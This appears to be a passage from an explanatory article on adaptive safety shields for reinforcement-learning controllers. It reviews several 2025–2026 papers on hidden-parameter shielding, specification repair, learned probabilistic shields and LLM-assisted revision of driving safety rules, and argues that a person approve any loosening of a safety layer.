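The best window is about 14 steps. A window of 100 steps is worse than using only the latest error. In general, the best window length n satisfies n²(n + 1) = 2σ²/d², so the best window is longer when drift is slower. If the drift were a tenth as fast, the best window would be about 68 steps.

If a software upgrade suddenly cuts the bias from 2 degrees to 0.5, a 14-day average of past errors still subtracts 1.25 degrees a week later. An operator who knows the date of the upgrade can instead discard the older errors, but then has to wait for new ones. With σ = 2, it takes four new measurements to reduce the correction's typical error to 1 degree and 16 to reduce it to half a degree.

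Weather services can do this easily because new measurements arrive every day, regardless of the forecast. Guan and colleagues retrained their correction for every forecast date, and their program set the window based on recent results. Forecasts for four weeks ahead are harder to correct because each error becomes known only 28 days after the forecast is made. With that delay, the best window in the example shrinks to 7 steps, and the typical error rises to 1.8 degrees. Hindcasts from the same season help because much of the drift is seasonal.

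Other corrections get no new reference data. An air sensor on a private house usually has no regulatory monitor beside it, and a climate projection for the 2090s has no measurements at all. A shield gets some new data, because the machine produces it with every action, but only about the actions the machine takes.

### Inferring hidden properties from recent motion

A robot moves differently when it carries a heavier load or drives onto a slippery floor, even if no sensor measures its mass or the friction. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, infer such properties from how the robot has been moving. They predict the next state as a weighted sum:

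predicted next state = b₁·g₁(s, a) + … + b_k·g_k(s, a)

The g terms are neural networks, trained in advance on 1,000 simulated runs and then frozen. For a new robot, the program only has to find the weights b that best fit the movements seen so far. This is a small least-squares problem, which it can solve while the robot drives. The shield then works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, its command goes through unchecked.
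2. Otherwise, the policy proposes several commands, and the program predicts where each would lead.
3. Each command gets a score, which is the predicted clearance beyond the required distance, minus 2Γ.
4. The robot carries out one of the best commands with a positive score. If there are none, it takes the command with the highest score.

The margin Γ comes from adaptive conformal prediction, so it grows when recent predictions have been poor. It is subtracted twice from the predicted clearance because the program may be wrong about both the robot's position and the obstacle's. If the predicted clearance is 0.5 metres and Γ is 0.1, the score is 0.3.

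Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on the long-run share of unsafe steps:

share of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε is the share of steps at which no command gets a positive score. With δ = 2%, as in the paper's tests, and ε = 5%, the limit is 6.9%, or 69 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. The proof assumes that the margin covers the error with probability 1 − δ at every step, but adaptive conformal prediction ensures that coverage only on average over time.

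The tests used two simulated robots with four tasks each. Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between runs but stayed constant within a run. Kwon and colleagues' method had to infer these values, while the comparison method, RCPO, received them. Kwon and colleagues' method also penalized risky commands during training. With 10 proposals per step, its share of unsafe steps was lower than RCPO's in four of the eight tasks and higher in the other four. With 50 proposals, the share was lower in seven tasks, but the reward fell in six. Most of the differences in safety were no larger than the spread between the three training runs, so the method roughly matched RCPO on safety despite having less information.

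The shield checked 7–29% of steps, and runs took 5–45% longer. Kwon and colleagues also report a better balance of reward and safety than the other methods when the robots' properties were outside the training range.

### Repairing a broken assumption

Some changes violate an assumption about the environment instead of changing a numerical value. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) handles these changes by editing the shield's specification. In its first example, a mine pump must run after high water is detected. It must be off after methane is detected, because running it could cause an explosion. The shield's model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

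The repair starts when a monitor sees an assumption fail:

1. The system pauses normal operation.
2. A logic-learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A second program checks whether the machine can still follow all its rules under the weaker assumptions. If so, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, it produces an example of how the environment could force a violation. The logic learner uses such examples to weaken the rules until the machine can follow them.

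In the mine, the program drops the assumption, finds that the rules now conflict, and changes the first one to "run the pump after high water if there is no methane". Logic alone can't determine which rule to change. Georgescu and colleagues chose the pumping rule because they considered an explosion the greater danger.

The learners trained in a simulated mine where the assumption held and were tested where it sometimes failed. Rewards are negative because they are penalties for electricity, switching and high water.

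| Controller | Test runs that followed the repaired rules | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learned policy with a fixed shield | 0% | −747 |
| Learned policy with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller computed from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |

The fixed shield enforced both original rules when it could and otherwise allowed the learner's action. It could enforce them 99% of the time, yet every test run contained a violation. The adaptive shield eliminated the violations with little loss of reward. But its score was based on the repaired rules, so a run in which the water rises while methane keeps the pump off still counts as a success.

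The second test was the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield's model assumed a loss of one unit of oxygen per step, but in testing the loss doubled once the supply had fallen to 48 units. The repair kept the rule about oxygen and dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest levels. The submarine never ran out of oxygen with the adaptive shield but almost always did with a fixed one. The average reward with the adaptive shield was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that used the repaired rules from the start.

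This change was easy to repair. The specification already included a variable for faster oxygen loss and a rule for its effect, so the program only had to drop the assumption that faster loss never happens. The submarine also had time to surface. It rises 4 units of depth per step, so from the maximum depth of 92 it needs 23 steps and, at the doubled rate, 46 units of oxygen. If the loss had doubled when only 20 units of oxygen remained, a submarine at that depth would have run out before surfacing under any rules, and the repair would have had to weaken the oxygen rule itself.

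Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification fits the observed events and that the machine can follow it. After the repair, the guarantee is only that the new rules hold as long as the new assumptions do. These rules may be weaker than the old ones but are never stricter.

Some assumptions can't trigger a repair. To make sure high water eventually goes down, the mine's specification also assumes that methane will always eventually clear for two steps in a row. However long the methane lasts, it could still clear later, so the monitor can only issue a warning.

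### Rebuilding a shield from counted outcomes

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of each action's possible results but not their probabilities. The program counts how often each result occurs while the machine learns its task. Every 1,000 attempts, it turns the counts into a range for each probability and rebuilds the shield from the worst values in those ranges. The shield allows actions that leave at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action meets that threshold, it allows those whose chance of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

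At first there is no data, so nearly every action looks dangerous to the shield. It can't distinguish actions known to be high-risk from actions the machine has hardly tried. To learn which are which, the machine ignores the shield on 5% of steps and picks an action at random. In a run of 100 steps, the chance of at least one such step is over 99%.

In most of the five simulated environments, the learned shields were about as safe in training as shields built from the true probabilities. In an aircraft test, however, the final policy failed in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% threshold. The program had too little data on the other aircraft's random movements, so the shield mostly fell back on the least bad action. The shield also kept the aircraft on a mediocre route it had tried often, because less familiar routes had wider ranges and looked riskier.

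Rebuilding the shield more often didn't reliably help. The table shows two of the environments. In "antlion", an ant has to get around a predator, and in "gravity", the agent collects rewards near a gravity well.

| Attempts between updates | Antlion: reward | Antlion: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.7 | 9.7% | −2.3 | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 4.5% | 8.3 | 3.9% |
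| 2,000 | 6.1 | 4.0% | 12.9 | 8.2% |

Each shield update changes which actions the learner can use, so the learner's reward sometimes dropped for a while afterwards. The usual convergence proofs don't cover these updates because they require a fixed shield.

Only one of the three estimation methods that Brorholt and colleagues tested gives a statistical guarantee from a limited amount of data, and it needs more data than their default. The program also assumes that the true probabilities never change, so it keeps all its counts. After a change, the old counts would slow its response. In the earlier corridor example, suppose the robot has slipped 100 times in 10,000 steps, and then the floor wears smooth and the chance of slipping rises from 1% to 3%. A shield that uses the overall average blocks the corridor when its estimate passes 1.27%, which takes about 1,600 more steps and nearly 50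 falls.

If the estimate uses only the last 1,000 steps, it passes the limit after about 140 steps and four falls. But a window this short is noisy, and even on the old floor the estimate would exceed the limit about a fifth of the time.

### Hidden outcomes of blocked actions

Once the shield blocks the corridor, the robot stops walking there and collects no new counts. If someone then repairs the floor, the shield gets no data that reflect the repair. The machine's own data can therefore show that an allowed action has become dangerous, but not that a blocked one has become safe. Discarding old data makes this worse for a cautious shield, because with fewer data the estimated range of risk is wider and its worst case is higher.

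Kwon and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem, because a robot can learn about friction from any movement, including safe ones. Its prediction for a blocked action is then only as good as the networks that connect that action to other actions. Georgescu and colleagues' repair has a different form of the problem. It only weakens assumptions and rules, so if the submarine's oxygen loss returned to normal, someone would have to restore the abandoned rescue goals.

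The direct solution is to try blocked actions occasionally, as Brorholt and colleagues do, but this risks the harm the shield was meant to prevent. When they limited random exploration to allowed actions, the learner missed better routes in the antlion and gravity environments, though the limit made little difference to the reward in some other environments.

In the corridor example, the robot must take about 234 steps without a slip before we can conclude with 95% confidence that its chance of slipping is below 1.27% per step. If the floor is still smooth, it will almost certainly fall before then. Even if the repair has cut the chance of slipping to 0.5% per step, the robot has a 31% chance of completing the test without a fall. A safety harness or a good simulator would make the test much safer.

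### Between the change and the update

All three shields lose their guarantee for a while after a change. Kwon and colleagues' robot drives its first 100 steps without the conformal margin, because the program is still collecting the errors needed to calculate it. Brorholt and colleagues' shield can be out of date for up to 1,000 attempts. Georgescu and colleagues pause the machine, but warn that the repair can be slow for large specifications.

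A video game can be paused while a new shield is computed, but a physical machine has to run on a fallback until the shield is ready. A mine pump is either on or off during the computation, and water keeps flowing in. A car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres for every second the computation takes.

### Letting a language model edit the rules

An LLM can propose changes to rules much faster than an engineer. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a rule that predicts when a simulated car will stay in its lane. The rule's prediction differed from the simulator's result in 27 of 198 runs. For each mismatch, a program looks for the smallest change to the scene that makes the simulator's result match the rule. The LLM receives the pairs of original and changed scenes, the rule, and a grammar listing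 the permitted symbols, and returns a revised rule. If the revision contradicts other rules or makes them wrong, the program prompts the LLM again.

All eight model versions eliminated all 27 disagreements. But Gaaloul and colleagues measured this on the same 198 runs that had guided the revisions, so the result doesn't show that the new rules would work in other scenes. In their worked example, a rule predicts success when the vehicle ahead is less than 5 units away. One run fails at 4.2 units and another succeeds at 4.0, so the LLM lowers the limit to 4.1. The new rule fits both runs, but it predicts success only when the car follows very closely, which may not hold in other scenes.

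The researchers found several kinds of errors:

- **Broken format.** One version of DeepSeek put the rule in a code block and added an extra pair of brackets. The grammar was only an instruction in the prompt, and no parser enforced it.
- **Unjustified limits.** A model could turn "greater than 0" into "between 0 and 8", which looks safer but may have no basis in the operating conditions specified for the car.
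- **New variables.** A version of Gemini added conditions on a quantity that the original rule didn't mention.

The quality of a model's explanation did not indicate the quality of its revision. GPT-5's "Thinking" version made small, valid changes but got a low score for its explanation, while models that rewrote more of the rule tended to give fuller justifications. These models are no longer the newest, and later ones may make fewer formatting mistakes. However, even a better model could not determine from 198 runs what happens in scenes that nobody simulated.

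Gaaloul and colleagues kept the underlying requirement and the car's permitted operating conditions fixed. They treated a revised rule as a hypothesis about when the car is safe, not as permission for the car to do more.

### Who may loosen a safety layer

An automatic update can be wrong for the same reasons as any other learned component, which is an argument for putting a fixed layer around it:

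allowed actions = actions the adaptive layer allows and the fixed layer also allows

If no action passes both, the fixed layer decides. Its guarantee then holds regardless of the updates, just as the proof for a Simplex switch holds regardless of what the advanced controller does. Kwon and colleagues similarly recommend using their shield as one layer among several, and warn that people may trust its probabilistic guarantee outside the conditions the shield was built for.

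For the braking car, the adaptive layer could estimate the available deceleration from recent stops, while the fixed layer uses a value of at most 8 m/s². If the estimate falls to 2 m/s² on ice, the car starts braking 100 metres before an obstacle instead of 25. If a faulty sensor raises the estimate to 12 m/s², the adaptive layer alone would start braking at about 17 metres, but the fixed layer still starts at 25. Updates can therefore make this car brake earlier than the fixed layer requires, but never later.

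The fixed layer can become outdated too. On ice, a limit of 8 m/s² gives no protection, so safety depends on the adaptive layer detecting the ice in time. A fixed limit of 2 m/s² would protect on ice, but it would be needlessly cautious on dry roads, and no update could change that. Fixed rules can also conflict, as they did in the mine. If both original rules were in the fixed layer, it would permit no action when water and methane occurred together, and no update could help.

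A fixed layer therefore works best with a few rules that the machine can always follow together, such as a ban on running the pump after methane is detected. People must still be able to change the layer, but through a slower process that requires evidence from outside the running system. It is reasonable to let software tighten the rules immediately but require a person to approve any loosening. This works for machines that can stop safely. Keeping the pump always on or always off can be dangerous, so someone has to decide in advance which danger matters more.
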